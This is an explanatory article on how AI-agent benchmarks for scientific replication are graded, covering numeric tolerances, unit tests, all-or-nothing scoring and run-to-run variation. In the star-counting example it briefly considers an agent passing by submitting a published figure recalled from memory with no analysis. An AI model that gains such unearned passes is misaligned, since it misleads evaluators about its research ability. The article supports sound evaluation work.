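# Grading AI agents on scientific replication: numeric answers and unit-tested code

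## What is graded when an agent replicates a study?

Many published studies report numbers that researchers got by running code on a dataset. Someone else with the same data should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same numbers. In recent years, research groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) to test whether AI agents can do this. An agent here is a language model that completes a task in steps, using tools to do things like run code and read files. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the agent's submission is correct.

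Replication is a convenient stand-in for research ability because a published study provides answers to grade against, which new research lacks. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) treats reproducing existing work as a necessary step towards agents that conduct new research. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points to a more immediate use, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust. Benchmark scores therefore serve as evidence of how far AI can do research, and careless grading can make AI look more or less capable than it is.

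### What the agent receives and what it hands in

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an astrophysics benchmark, gives the agent a masked paper (one with the result values removed), the dataset and written instructions for each result it has to obtain. The agent runs code and edits files in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, for at most six hours and five million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A scaffold, the software around the model, provides its tools, instructions and limits. At the end, the agent submits a short text in JSON, a structured data format, containing labelled numbers and no explanation.

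Other benchmarks differ in nearly all these respects. Siegel and colleagues supply the original authors' code and data, with three levels of help. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right figures in it. At the middle level, it receives instructions and a recipe for building the software environment, and at the hardest, only the instructions. Salunkhe and colleagues provide the paper and whatever its authors released, and limit computing power instead of tokens, allowing up to 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers fields from antenna design to computational chemistry, the agent can see the paper's reported values, has a time limit of 4 to 72 hours depending on the task, and must deliver a code package that someone else can run.

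Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, withhold the most from their agents, which never see the paper they are replicating. The agents receive a summary of its methods, the original data and its results tables with the cells blanked out, and they write one script per table to fill in the cells.

The agent's submission limits what a grader can check. If the agent submits only a list of numbers, the grader can judge only those numbers. If the agent submits code, the grader can also run it on the original data or on other inputs.

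### Rerunning and re-implementation

Access to the authors' code changes the agent's task more than any other input. *Rerunning* means obtaining a study's results with the authors' own code and data. This is often not trivial, because old code may depend on software versions that nobody wrote down. *Re-implementation* means writing new code from the paper's description to obtain the results from the same data. Kohler and colleagues, who borrow the scheme from the economists Dreber and Johannesson, add one more kind of check on the same data, which is to change reasonable analytical choices to see whether the result survives. CORE-Bench tests rerunning, while ReplicationBench and the work of Kohler and colleagues test re-implementation.

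RECLAIM, which sorts 100 machine-learning papers by what their authors released, gives a rough idea of the gap in difficulty. The best of four agents reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and trained models available, but the best result was only 15% when the agent had to write the code itself. The two groups contain different papers, so missing code may not account for the whole difference. Re-implementation is not always so hard. Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 social-science papers that human checkers had already reproduced, and the three best agents obtained regression coefficients with the right sign more than 85% of the time.

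Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" as consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) describes a 2011 workshop where two consecutive speakers gave opposite definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its two definitions around 2020 to match other fields, according to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024).

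Benchmark names also use "replicate" inconsistently, so a benchmark's list of inputs is a safer guide to what it measures than its title. ReplicationBench involves no new data, so its title is wrong under the National Academies' definitions. OpenAI's PaperBench also uses "replicate" to mean re-implementing machine-learning papers. ReplicatorBench (2026) does require agents to look for new data to test a published claim.

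### Checking a number, testing a function

Most automatic grading takes one of two forms. In a numeric task, the grader compares submitted numbers with the ground truth, the value it treats as correct. It usually allows a margin of error, called the tolerance, so a submitted value *x* passes if |*x* − *g*| ≤ *t*, where *g* is the ground truth and *t* is the tolerance. In ReplicationBench, the ground truth is the paper's own result, and if a task asks for several numbers, all of them must pass. Siegel and colleagues instead ran each study's code three times. They accept an answer that falls within a 95% prediction interval, a range computed from those runs that should contain the next run's result with 95% probability.

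In a code task, the grader runs the submitted code, usually against unit tests. A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code with a known input and checks the output. The practice comes from software engineering. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, grades repairs to real software with the tests that accompanied the original human repair. Benchmark makers can mask functions in scientific code much as they mask numbers. They delete a function from the study's program and have the agent write it again. The ground truth is what the function should return for each input.

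Some benchmarks use alternatives to numeric answers and unit tests. PaperBench relies on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model scores one by one. *PAPERBENCHX* combines a rubric with a clean rerun. It runs the agent's submitted workflow again from scratch in a fresh environment and grades only what that run produces.

Any of these graders can pass a wrong or unearned result (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false fail). Suppose an agent deserves to pass a share *p* of tasks, and the grader wrongly fails a share *f* of the good submissions and wrongly passes a share *q* of the bad ones. The published score is then *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. If both error rates are 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, weak agents score too high and strong agents too low. An agent that deserves 20% scores 26%, with nearly a third of its passes unearned, while an agent that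 deserves 90% scores 82%.

CORE-Bench went through the second of these situations. Its hardest level looked unsolved until an outside researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold. After that run and hand correction of a few grading errors, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard declared the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a top score of 100% on a corrected version. Output format can lower a strong model's score just as much. In *BixBench3* (2026), a computational-biology benchmark, Claude Opus 5 came seventh largely because of format errors such as renamed columns, which the grader treated as missing. False passes do a different kind of harm by crediting agents with research skills they may not have.

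### One task, graded twice

A small task from ReplicationBench shows how the two methods diverge. It comes from Bennett and Bovy (2018), in *Vertical waves in the solar neighbourhood in Gaia DR2*, a study of whether the disc of the Milky Way is oscillating. They used the second data release from Gaia, a European Space Agency mission that maps stars. For one part of the study they needed nearby stars with a measured radial velocity, the speed at which a star approaches or recedes. The task is to count them. A star qualifies if it meets four conditions:

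- its parallax is greater than zero;
- its parallax is more than five times the measurement error;
- it has a recorded radial velocity;
- its distance from the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy, is at most 250 parsecs (about 815 light years).

Parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth circles the Sun, and nearer stars shift more. Bennett and Bovy take distance to be 1/parallax, in thousands of parsecs when the parallax is in thousandths of an arcsecond. Distance along the plane is then cos(*b*)/parallax, where *b* is the star's angle above or below the plane. The last condition therefore describes a cylinder around the Sun, so a star far above the plane can still qualify.

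The numeric grading checks only whether the agent's output matches the expected integer, 864,268. The tolerance is zero, so an agent that submits 864,267 fails.

A hypothetical code version of this task, which is not part of ReplicationBench, would require the agent to submit a function that takes any table of stars and returns the rows that meet the four conditions. The grader might call the function on three tiny tables of invented stars, A, B and C.

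| Star | Parallax (thousandths of an arcsecond) | Error | Radial velocity (km/s) | Angle from plane | Distance along plane (parsecs) | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0.1 | 12 | 0° | 100 | keep |
| A2 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 0° | 100 | drop: parallax only four times the error |
| A3 | 10 | 0.1 | missing | 0° | 100 | drop: no velocity |
| A4 | 2 | 0.1 | −8 | 0° | 500 | drop: too far |
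| B1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 80° | 87 | keep: high above the plane, but inside the cylinder |
| B2 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 10° | 492 | drop: too far |
| C1 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0° | 250 | keep: exactly on the limit |
| C2 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 0° | 256 | drop: just outside |

Each table has its own unit test. For example, the test for table C passes only if the function returns only C1. Five hypothetical submissions would be graded as follows.

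| Submission | Numeric check | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function, run on the full Gaia table | pass | all pass |
| Sphere of 250 parsecs instead of a cylinder | fail | B fails |
| "Less than 250" instead of "at most 250" | almost certainly pass | C fails |
| Correct function, run on only part of the Gaia table | fail | all pass |
| 864,268 recalled from the published paper, no analysis | pass | fail: no function to run |

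Both graders detect the sphere error, but only the unit tests locate it. The numeric check shows that the count is wrong, which could have many causes. The code fails the test on table B but passes on A and C, which points to its treatment of stars above the plane.

The star on the limit is a more awkward case. Real parallaxes have many decimal places, so a Gaia star at exactly 250 parsecs is very unlikely, and "less than" and "at most" should give the same count unless the test includes an invented star. The task's instructions specify "at most", so by that standard the unit test is right to fail code that uses "less than". But Bennett and Bovy's printed query for a companion sample uses "less than", and they describe the cylinder for the radial-velocity stars as the same kind of cut. An agent that follows the paper closely could therefore fail the test over a difference that doesn't affect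 the science, which someone who insists on the paper's wording would call a false fail.

Running a correct function on part of the data produces the opposite pattern. The unit tests use invented tables as input and don't read the Gaia file, so they cannot detect that the agent loaded only half of it. They can also miss differences between the invented tables and the real one. If the real file marks a missing velocity with a special code that the function treats as a number, the function will keep stars it should drop, and all three tests will still pass. The numeric check covers every step from loading the file to producing the answer.

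It covers only the end of that chain, however, and a submitted 864,268 looks the same whether the agent counted the stars or remembered the figure. Bennett and Bovy print the figure in their paper, so the benchmark team masks it. An accidental match is much less of a concern, because the answer is a six-digit count with no tolerance. Christine Ye (2025) writes in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* that the team had fairly high trust in exact matching because it deliberately chose papers whose core result was an exact value.

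Neither method would detect an agent leaving out the first condition, because a parallax more than five times its (positive) error is already greater than zero. The count and the function's output on every valid table would stay the same. Only someone reading the code would notice the omission, which is harmless in this case.

The methods also differ in how far a mistake spreads. Another task from the same paper uses these stars to study vertical motion in the disc, so an agent that selects the wrong stars may fail that task too, even if its later code is sound. Ye says an early error can make nearly every later calculation wrong, and calls this one of the big issues with grading end results. Unit tests avoid this problem because each one gives fresh, correct input to the function it tests.

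## How did one benchmark grade numbers and code side by side?

ReplicationBench, the source of the star-counting task, grades only the final results that agents submit. An earlier version, described in *ResearchBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also graded code. The team presented it at a workshop on machine learning in astrophysics in mid-2025, with 121 tasks from 22 papers. Some tasks required numbers, and others required code that passed custom unit tests. Later that year the team released ReplicationBench, with 111 tasks from 20 papers, and described only numeric answers.

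The scoring rule is strict and hardly changed between the two versions. An agent can get most of a paper's numbers right and still score close to zero, so the benchmark's low scores are hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

### Building the benchmark

The project began when Christine Ye asked o1, an OpenAI model, to replicate Ye's first paper as lead author. o1's code didn't always run, but it captured much of the core idea. The paper later became part of the benchmark, and the best model scored about 50% on it.

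Ye and colleagues had little money and relied on volunteers. They invited astrophysicists to propose their own papers and selected those with several numerical results, accessible data and core calculations that run in under six hours on standard hardware. The papers' authors supplied their source code and helped write up to ten tasks per paper. The team chose to grade end results partly because this costs less than writing and applying a detailed rubric for each paper.

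The tasks in ResearchBench are mostly data analysis. Of the 121 tasks, 36 involve summary statistics or direct measurements and 33 involve fitting a model, while only six involve physical simulations or theoretical calculations. Each task has a difficulty rating based on how long an expert would need, from 1 (a few minutes) to 10 (a month or more), though no task received a 10.

### What happened to the code tasks?

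For a code task, the ResearchBench grader ran the agent's code against the tests and gave either full credit or none. Where exact agreement was unrealistic, the paper's author set a tolerance for the test. Ye and colleagues mention "all-close assertions", a common check that compares two arrays of numbers element by element and fails if any pair differs by more than the tolerance. If a function returns the density of matter at 100 distances from a galaxy's centre, a single value outside the tolerance fails the check.

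Grading a code task can therefore end with the same comparison used to grade a numeric task, but the grader first runs the code itself on inputs that the test's author chose.

Ye and colleagues do not say how many of the 121 tasks required code, and they give no example of a unit test. They also report only one combined score per model, so readers cannot tell whether agents did better at producing numbers or at writing functions, which is probably the most interesting thing a mixed benchmark could have shown.

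All 111 tasks in ReplicationBench carry the label "numeric", but the prompts still contain traces of the older design. The agents' instructions mention "numerical or code outputs". The team also had a language model draft tasks for an extension of the benchmark, and that model's instructions include a field for the "kind" of task, with a note that it is "usually" numeric. Ye and colleagues do not explain why they dropped code tasks, and Ye does not discuss the change in the later blog post.

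Two papers on the first version's task list are missing from the second's. One, on anomaly-detection challenges, had a single task. The other, which had five, describes lenstronomy, a software package for modelling gravitational lenses. Three more papers lost five tasks in total, and one paper gained a task. Code tasks would have suited the lenstronomy paper, since its main product is software, but it is only a guess that it had any. If any of the surviving papers had code tasks, the team must have either removed them or rewritten them to produce numbers.

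Some of ReplicationBench's numeric tasks resemble code tasks. In one, the agent must write a program to convert raw output from a cosmological simulation into a three-dimensional grid of matter density, saved in a specified file format. A unit test could check the file's dimensions and many of its cells, but the numeric task checks only one cell. The agent divides its value for that cell by the value in a reference grid and submits the ratio, which should be within 0.01 of 1. In another task, the agent makes a map that places similar X-ray sources close together, calculates the map's similarity to the published one, and submits that score. The expected answer is 1, a perfect match.

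In both cases the agent runs a comparison that the grader would run in a code task, and the number it submits is easy to guess. Asking for a number instead of code makes a task simpler to grade, but here it removed most of what a test of the code would have checked.

Two of ReplicationBench's "numeric" tasks require the names of galaxies, such as those with an actively feeding black hole at the centre, so the grader has to match text as well as numbers.

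### From a single value to a benchmark score

The calculation has three steps:

1. A task earns 1 point if all its values are within tolerance, and 0 otherwise.
2. A paper's score is the average over its tasks.
3. The benchmark score is the average over all papers.

ResearchBench's score is (1/*P*) Σₚ (1/*n*ₚ) Σⱼ *s*ₚⱼ, where *P* is the number of papers, *n*ₚ is the number of tasks for paper *p*, and *s*ₚⱼ is 1 if the agent passed task *j* and 0 if it failed. The benchmark scored code and numeric tasks the same way, so a working function counted as much as a correct list of numbers.

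Because the last step averages over papers, a task counts for less when its paper has more tasks. In ReplicationBench, a study of how galaxies' brightness in different colours relates to their other properties has ten tasks, each worth 0.5% of the total score, while a study of clouds on Mars has two, each worth 2.5%. The imbalance was larger in ResearchBench, where the anomaly-detection paper's only task was worth 4.5%, about ten times as much as each of the ten galaxy tasks. Averaging by paper stops a study with many tasks from dominating the total score, but one or two results then decide the score for a study with few tasks.

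Ye and colleagues tell agents not to guess and to submit an empty value when they cannot compute a result, but the grading rule gives an empty value the same zero as a wrong answer.

The paper also reports a difficulty-weighted score, in which harder tasks count for more, but it doesn't give the formula. If the weights are the difficulty ratings, a task rated 8 counts four times as much as a task rated 2. But the scale is logarithmic, so the harder task would take an expert far more than four times as long. The weighted score would then still give long tasks much less credit per hour of expert work than short ones.

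### One wrong value fails the task

The first step is the strictest, as one task from the extension to the main benchmark shows. The agent has to find three peaks in the mass distribution of black holes in merging pairs and report three numbers for each: the median position and the two ends of a 90% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, given the model and data). If an agent gets each of the nine values right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, it passes the task with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

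In the main benchmark, 60 of the 111 tasks require more than one value, and some require many more than nine. The table shows how the chance of passing falls as the number of values rises, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Task | Values required | Pass rate if each value is right 90% of the time | Pass rate if each value is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nearby stars | 1 | 90% | 99% |
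| Locate three peaks in black-hole masses | 9 | 39% | 91% |
| Tune a method for finding galaxy groups | 15 | 21% | 86% |
| Compare four clustering methods | 19 | 14% | 83% |
| Fit a slope, with its error, for each of 19 galaxies | 38 | 2% | 68% |

The slope-fitting task has a difficulty rating of only 2. That may be a fair estimate of the time an expert would need, since the same short calculation repeats for every galaxy. But the rating predicts poorly whether an agent will pass, because an agent with 37 correct values and one wrong one scores zero, the same as an agent that submits nothing.

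Errors in real tasks are rarely independent, so the rule is usually less severe than the table suggests. The nine black-hole values all come from the same set of curves, so an agent that loads the wrong file will probably get all nine wrong. If errors always occurred together, an agent that gets each value right 90% of the time would also pass the task 90% of the time. Most cases probably lie between this extreme and full independence. Suppose a shared mistake ruins all nine values in 5% of runs, and independent mistakes make up the rest of each value's 10% error rate. The pass rate is then 0.95 × (0.9/0.95)⁹, or about 58%.

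Partial credit within the task would give an average of 90% in all of these cases. Under the all-or-nothing rule, agents with equal accuracy on single values can therefore get very different scores. An agent that occasionally misreads the whole task scores higher than one that often gets a single number wrong, because its mistakes are clustered together.

To set a higher standard of correctness, Ye and colleagues require an agent to get related results right together, such as an estimate and its uncertainty. This is reasonable for that pair, because an astrophysicist would not accept a measurement with the wrong error bar as a successful replication. It also makes a lucky pass less likely. The argument is weaker for 19 separate galaxies, where a partly correct answer is clearly useful. The benchmark gives no partial credit within a task, but it includes easy and hard tasks from the same paper,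 so an agent can get credit for part of a paper.

### Errors that carry over between tasks

The star count is one of many tasks that feed into others from the same paper. In ReplicationBench, 65 of the 111 tasks list at least one "parent", an earlier task whose result they need. The ten galaxy tasks contain a chain of six:

- select a sample of galaxies (the right answer is 27,056, give or take 100);
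- find the two combinations of brightness measurements that capture most of the variation between galaxies;
- work out the formula that places each galaxy on a plane defined by those two combinations;
- map stellar mass and star formation onto the plane;
- estimate the galaxies' gas content;
- calculate how galaxies move across the plane as they use up their gas.

One agent works through all of a paper's tasks, and the grader never corrects its intermediate results. Suppose an agent completes each of the six tasks correctly 80% of the time when its input is correct, and a wrong result always makes the next one wrong too. It passes the first task 80% of the time but the last only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and it averages 49% across all six. If every task started from correct input, the same agent would average 80%. The drop may be smaller in practice, because a small early error can still leave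 later values within tolerance.

A good early result doesn't guarantee good input for later tasks. In one ReplicationBench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well at splitting the light from a galaxy's gas into a narrow and a broad component. For the next task it wrote new code that fitted only one component, and by the final task it was mixing results from the two analyses.

Ye writes that grading end results makes the benchmark challenging "partly for the wrong reasons", and gives these chains as a main example. Ye finds the resulting noise annoying but generally realistic for a long task. That seems right, because a researcher who hands an agent a whole project needs the final answer to be correct, and sound later code doesn't make an early mistake less damaging. But a row of zeros after one bad step is nearly useless for working out which skills the agent lacks. Ye adds that the spread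 of difficulty helps somewhat, since the easier tasks usually come first and an agent can earn credit for them before it makes a mistake.

### Average and best-of-N scores

Chains also make scores vary from run to run. In the six-step example, the agent completes the whole chain in 26% of runs, but the chance that at least one of six independent runs succeeds is 84%. Ye gives this as the reason the benchmark's best-of-N scores, which take the best result from several attempts, are so far above its averages.

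The table below gives the scores that Ye and colleagues report for both versions. ResearchBench covered only four of the seven models.

| Model | ResearchBench | ReplicationBench average | Best-of-N | Difficulty-weighted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 22% | 39% | 19% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 19% | 36% | 17% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 19% | 33% | 17% | 93% |
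| GPT-5 | – | 18% | 28% | 15% | 87% |
| o3 | 20% | 16% | 31% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 15% | 33% | 12% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 14% | 22% | 12% | 61% |

All seven models date from 2025, so these figures don't measure what current agents can do.

According to the abstract of the ReplicationBench paper, even the best models score under 20%, but in the results Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 22%. Ye and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They may have written the abstract before testing Sonnet 4.5, since every other model scored 19% or lower.

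Ye and colleagues conclude from the gap between average and best-of-N scores that models can do many of the tasks, but not reliably. The size of the gap is hard to interpret more precisely because the number of attempts and the meaning of "best" are unclear. The text gives three attempts per paper, but the table captions give six, and more attempts raise a best-of-N score even if the agent is no better. "Best" could refer to the best single run or to every task that passed at least once. If one run passes only the first of a paper's two tasks and another passes only the second, the score is 50% by the first method and 100% by the second.

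The choice between average and best-of-N also affects which model looks better. GPT-5 has a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (18% against 15%) but a lower best-of-N score (28% against 33%). For most uses the average is more relevant, because picking the best of several attempts requires the right answer, which a scientist with a new question doesn't have. Best-of-N is more useful as a rough indication of which tasks a model can solve at all.

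Difficulty weighting has a much smaller effect. It lowers every model's score by two or three percentage points, which is expected if agents do somewhat better on easier tasks, and it barely changes the models' ranking.

Completion rates, in the last column, may explain more of the differences between models. If "completed" means that the agent submitted an answer, dividing each model's average by its completion rate gives a rough success rate for the tasks it answered. This is between 20% and 25% for all seven models. o4-mini has the lowest average but the second-highest success rate, at 23%. It may have skipped the hardest tasks, which would raise this rate. Still, much of its deficit seems to come from tasks it didn't answer, and Ye and colleagues also observed that o3 and o4-mini were especially prone to stopping early.

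Time and token limits had a similar effect in ResearchBench, where an agent that failed to submit in time scored zero for the whole paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded one of these limits in 32% of its runs, or seven of the 22 papers. If those seven contributed nothing, its overall score of 13.4% implies an average of nearly 20% on the other 15. That is close to the 19% the same version scored in ReplicationBench, where the team raised the token limit from three million to five million. o3, which never exceeded the limits, scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ResearchBench but lower in ReplicationBench. The limits may not fully explain these differences, because the team also changed some tasks and had run each model only once per paper in ResearchBench.

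Small differences between models mean little. Ye and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of two or three percentage points for each ReplicationBench average, about the size of Sonnet 4.5's lead over the next two models. On the extension, which has 58 tasks from 11 other papers, GPT-5 came first with 25% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 19%. Those figures come from single runs, and the team warns that scores on the extension can shift by about five points between runs.

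### The 90-task Harbor version

Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, offers a shorter edition of ReplicationBench with 90 tasks from 17 papers. It omits all 21 tasks from three studies: one on how black holes affect the distribution of matter in simulations, one on dust and gas in nearby galaxies, and one on the link between galaxies and the dark matter around them. Harbor's task list includes no scores and no explanation for the omissions. Both tasks with galaxy names as answers were in the omitted study of nearby galaxies, so every remaining answer is a number.

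The more important change may be that each task has its own run command. In the original design, one agent received a whole paper and carried its results from task to task. In the Harbor version, a user can run a task from the end of a chain by itself, but 51 of the 90 tasks still depend on an earlier one, so an agent without the earlier results has to redo that work first. Running tasks separately would stop one bad run from spoiling a whole series, but it would also make some late tasks longer than their difficulty ratings imply.

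Running tasks separately also makes it tempting to report the share of all tasks passed, whereas Ye and colleagues average by paper. An agent that passed only the ten galaxy tasks would score 11% by the first method and 6% by the second. A result from the Harbor version is therefore comparable with the 2025 scores only if the user averages it by paper, and even then it covers three fewer papers.

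## How wide should the tolerance be?

A tolerance that is too narrow fails correct work, while one that is too wide lets an agent pass with a wrong answer or a guess. ReplicationBench's all-or-nothing rule makes the choice of width matter more. A sensible width depends on how much correct results vary. A benchmark team can measure that variation or estimate it by judgement, or it can partly avoid the problem by giving grades instead of a pass or fail.

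### Why correct runs differ

Many analyses use random numbers. A machine-learning model starts training from random settings, and a bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Repeating an analysis with the same seed reproduces the result, but changing the seed gives a slightly different result that is just as valid. Suppose a researcher estimates a p-value from 1,000 random draws, and the exact value is 0.04. The estimate has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or about 0.006, so one run might give 0.035 and the next 0.046.

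Setting a seed helps only if everyone runs the same code in the same order. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes a CORE-Bench question about a bootstrapped p-value from a study of trust in the police. The script sets its seed at the beginning, so an agent that runs only the bootstrap step draws different random numbers and gets a different answer.

Even without random numbers, two runs can disagree in the last digits. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, in a format called floating point, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among processors may add the parts in a different order each time. These differences are usually negligible, though a long simulation can amplify them.

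Software versions can matter much more. Another CORE-Bench question asks for a classifier's true positive rate, the share of real cases it detects. The answer differs between Python 3.12 with recent libraries and Python 3.6, which the original runs used.

Papers round their results. A printed 0.02 could stand for any value from 0.015 to 0.025, which is 25% either way, so a grader that uses the printed value as ground truth cannot reasonably require agreement within 1%.

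### Absolute, relative and combined tolerances

The simplest rule accepts a submitted value *a* if it is within a fixed amount *t* of the ground truth *b*, or |*a* − *b*| ≤ *t*. Here *t* is an *absolute tolerance*, given in the units of the result. This works well when the likely error has a known size, such as a few stars in a count or half a percentage point in an accuracy score.

A *relative tolerance* is a fraction of the ground truth, so the rule becomes |*a* − *b*| ≤ *r* × |*b*|. With *r* = 0.01, the margin is 10 for a result of 1,000 and 0.01 for a result of 1. A grader can therefore use one setting for results of very different sizes. An example scorer in *Custom Scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, takes the last number in a model's output and marks it correct if it is within a relative tolerance of the target.

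Relative tolerances become too strict near zero. If the ground truth is exactly 0, the margin is 0 too, and only an exact match passes. If a regression coefficient is 0.0001, a 1% margin is one millionth, even though the study may have measured the coefficient with an uncertainty of 0.05.

The usual remedy is to add the two kinds of margin together:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*b*|

The absolute part, *atol*, accounts for most of the tolerance when *b* is near zero, and the relative part, *rtol*, accounts for most of it when *b* is large. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, applies this rule to single numbers with `isclose` and to whole arrays with `allclose`. By default, *rtol* is 0.00001 and *atol* is 0.00000001. The table shows how these defaults work.

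| Ground truth | Submitted value | Difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | pass |
| 0.873 | 0.8734 | 0.0004 | 0.0000087 | fail |
| 0 | 0.000000005 | 0.000000005 | 0.00000001 | pass |
| 0.000000002 | 0.000000009 | 0.000000007 | 0.00000001 | pass |

The defaults are wide enough for floating-point noise but much too narrow for rounding, as the second row shows. In the last row, the submitted value is 4.5 times too large and still passes, because the absolute margin is bigger than the result. The effect of the absolute margin also depends on the units. If the last two values were lengths in kilometres, converting them to metres would make the same answer fail.

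The combined rule is also lopsided, since only *b* appears on the right-hand side. With *rtol* = 0.5 and no absolute margin, a submission of 1 passes against a ground truth of 2, but a submission of 2 fails against a ground truth of 1. This hardly matters for small tolerances.

### Measuring the variation in CORE-Bench

None of these rules supplies the width. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues estimated it from their three runs of each study's code.

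CORE-Bench uses 90 papers selected from 5,090 "capsules" on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code together with its data and software environment. The papers are in computer science, social science and medicine, and their code is in Python or R and runs in under 45 minutes. Half the papers are for developing agents and half are for testing them. Each paper becomes three tasks, which give the agent different amounts of help, for a total of 270 tasks.

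For each paper, the team wrote one to eight questions about the code's output, 181 in all. The questions cover details such as a model's test accuracy or the label on a figure's axis. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and every task includes at least one question that is hard to guess. The ground truth is the code's actual output, so a misprint in the paper doesn't affect grading.

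Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied at random. The team's paper gives no formula for the 95% prediction interval that decides which numbers pass, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, which shares several authors with it, prints the code for one. It is the standard formula:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean. The factor *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution and allows for the error in estimating that spread from few runs. The square root accounts for both the next run's variation around the true average and the error in estimating that average from a few runs. For three runs, *t* is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval is the mean ± 4.97*s*.

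Suppose three runs of a model give accuracies of 0.909, 0.912 and 0.915. Their mean is 0.912 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.003, so the margin is 4.97 × 0.003, or about 0.015. The grader accepts any answer from about 0.897 to 0.927.

A tolerance narrower than this would fail a lot of correct work, even though the three runs span only 0.006. If the grader accepted only values between the lowest and highest run, a fourth run would fail half the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. A 95% confidence interval for the mean would also be too narrow, because it estimates the average rather than the range in which the next run will fall. With three runs, it would contain the next result only about 84% of the time if results follow a normal distribution.

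More runs would narrow the interval considerably, as the table shows for a standard deviation of 0.003.

| Runs | Multiple of *s* | Margin when *s* = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 2.08 | 0.006 |

Going from three runs to five would cut the margin by more than a third. Two more runs are quick for a script that takes a few minutes, but every extra run of all 90 papers takes staff time.

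Three runs also give an unreliable estimate of the spread. They may land close together or far apart by chance, and the benchmark then applies the resulting interval to every agent it tests. For normally distributed results, the margin will be between about 1.1 and 8.6 times the true standard deviation in 90% of cases. At the low end, about a quarter of correct runs fall outside even a perfectly centred interval. The 95% is an average over many intervals, so the share of correct runs accepted on any particular question can be quite different.

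This has a limited effect on CORE-Bench because only 17 questions involve randomness. If all 17 had numeric answers and their intervals worked as intended, the grader would wrongly reject, on average, fewer than one answer from an agent that worked through all 90 papers correctly. The problem would be bigger in a benchmark made up mostly of machine-learning training runs. A correct agent would fail a task with eight independent random results about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

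Siegel and colleagues also excluded papers whose results varied a lot. Two runs of one rejected capsule gave 0.423 and 0.783 for the same probability. Whatever a third run gave, an interval based on all three would have covered every value from 0 to 1, so any probability would have passed. Excluding such papers makes grading possible, but it leaves CORE-Bench with little evidence about how agents handle noisy analyses.

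### When all three runs agree

If three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is zero, so the interval has zero width and only an exact match passes. For example, a program might write 0.8734 to a text file and print 0.873 on a figure. If the ground truth comes from the figure, an agent that reads the text file fails even though its answer is more precise.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team acknowledged this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). The intervals were meant to allow for rounding and other small variations, but where the team's own runs were deterministic, the grader penalised tiny floating-point differences. This was one of several faults that together affected nine tasks.

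The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, addresses the problem with two changes. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, its grader adds NumPy's default margins at both ends of the interval and accepts an unrounded answer when the ground truth is rounded. It needs both changes because the default margins cover floating-point noise but not rounding. For a ground truth of 0.873, they are about fifty times too small to cover the gap to 0.8734.

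Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks, has its own version of the benchmark by Siegel and colleagues. Since December 2025, this version has rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the ground truth before comparing them. This helps when the agent submits 0.8734 and the ground truth is 0.873, but not when the two are reversed. Rounding can also magnify a tiny difference. To three decimals, 0.87249999 becomes 0.872 and 0.87250001 becomes 0.873.

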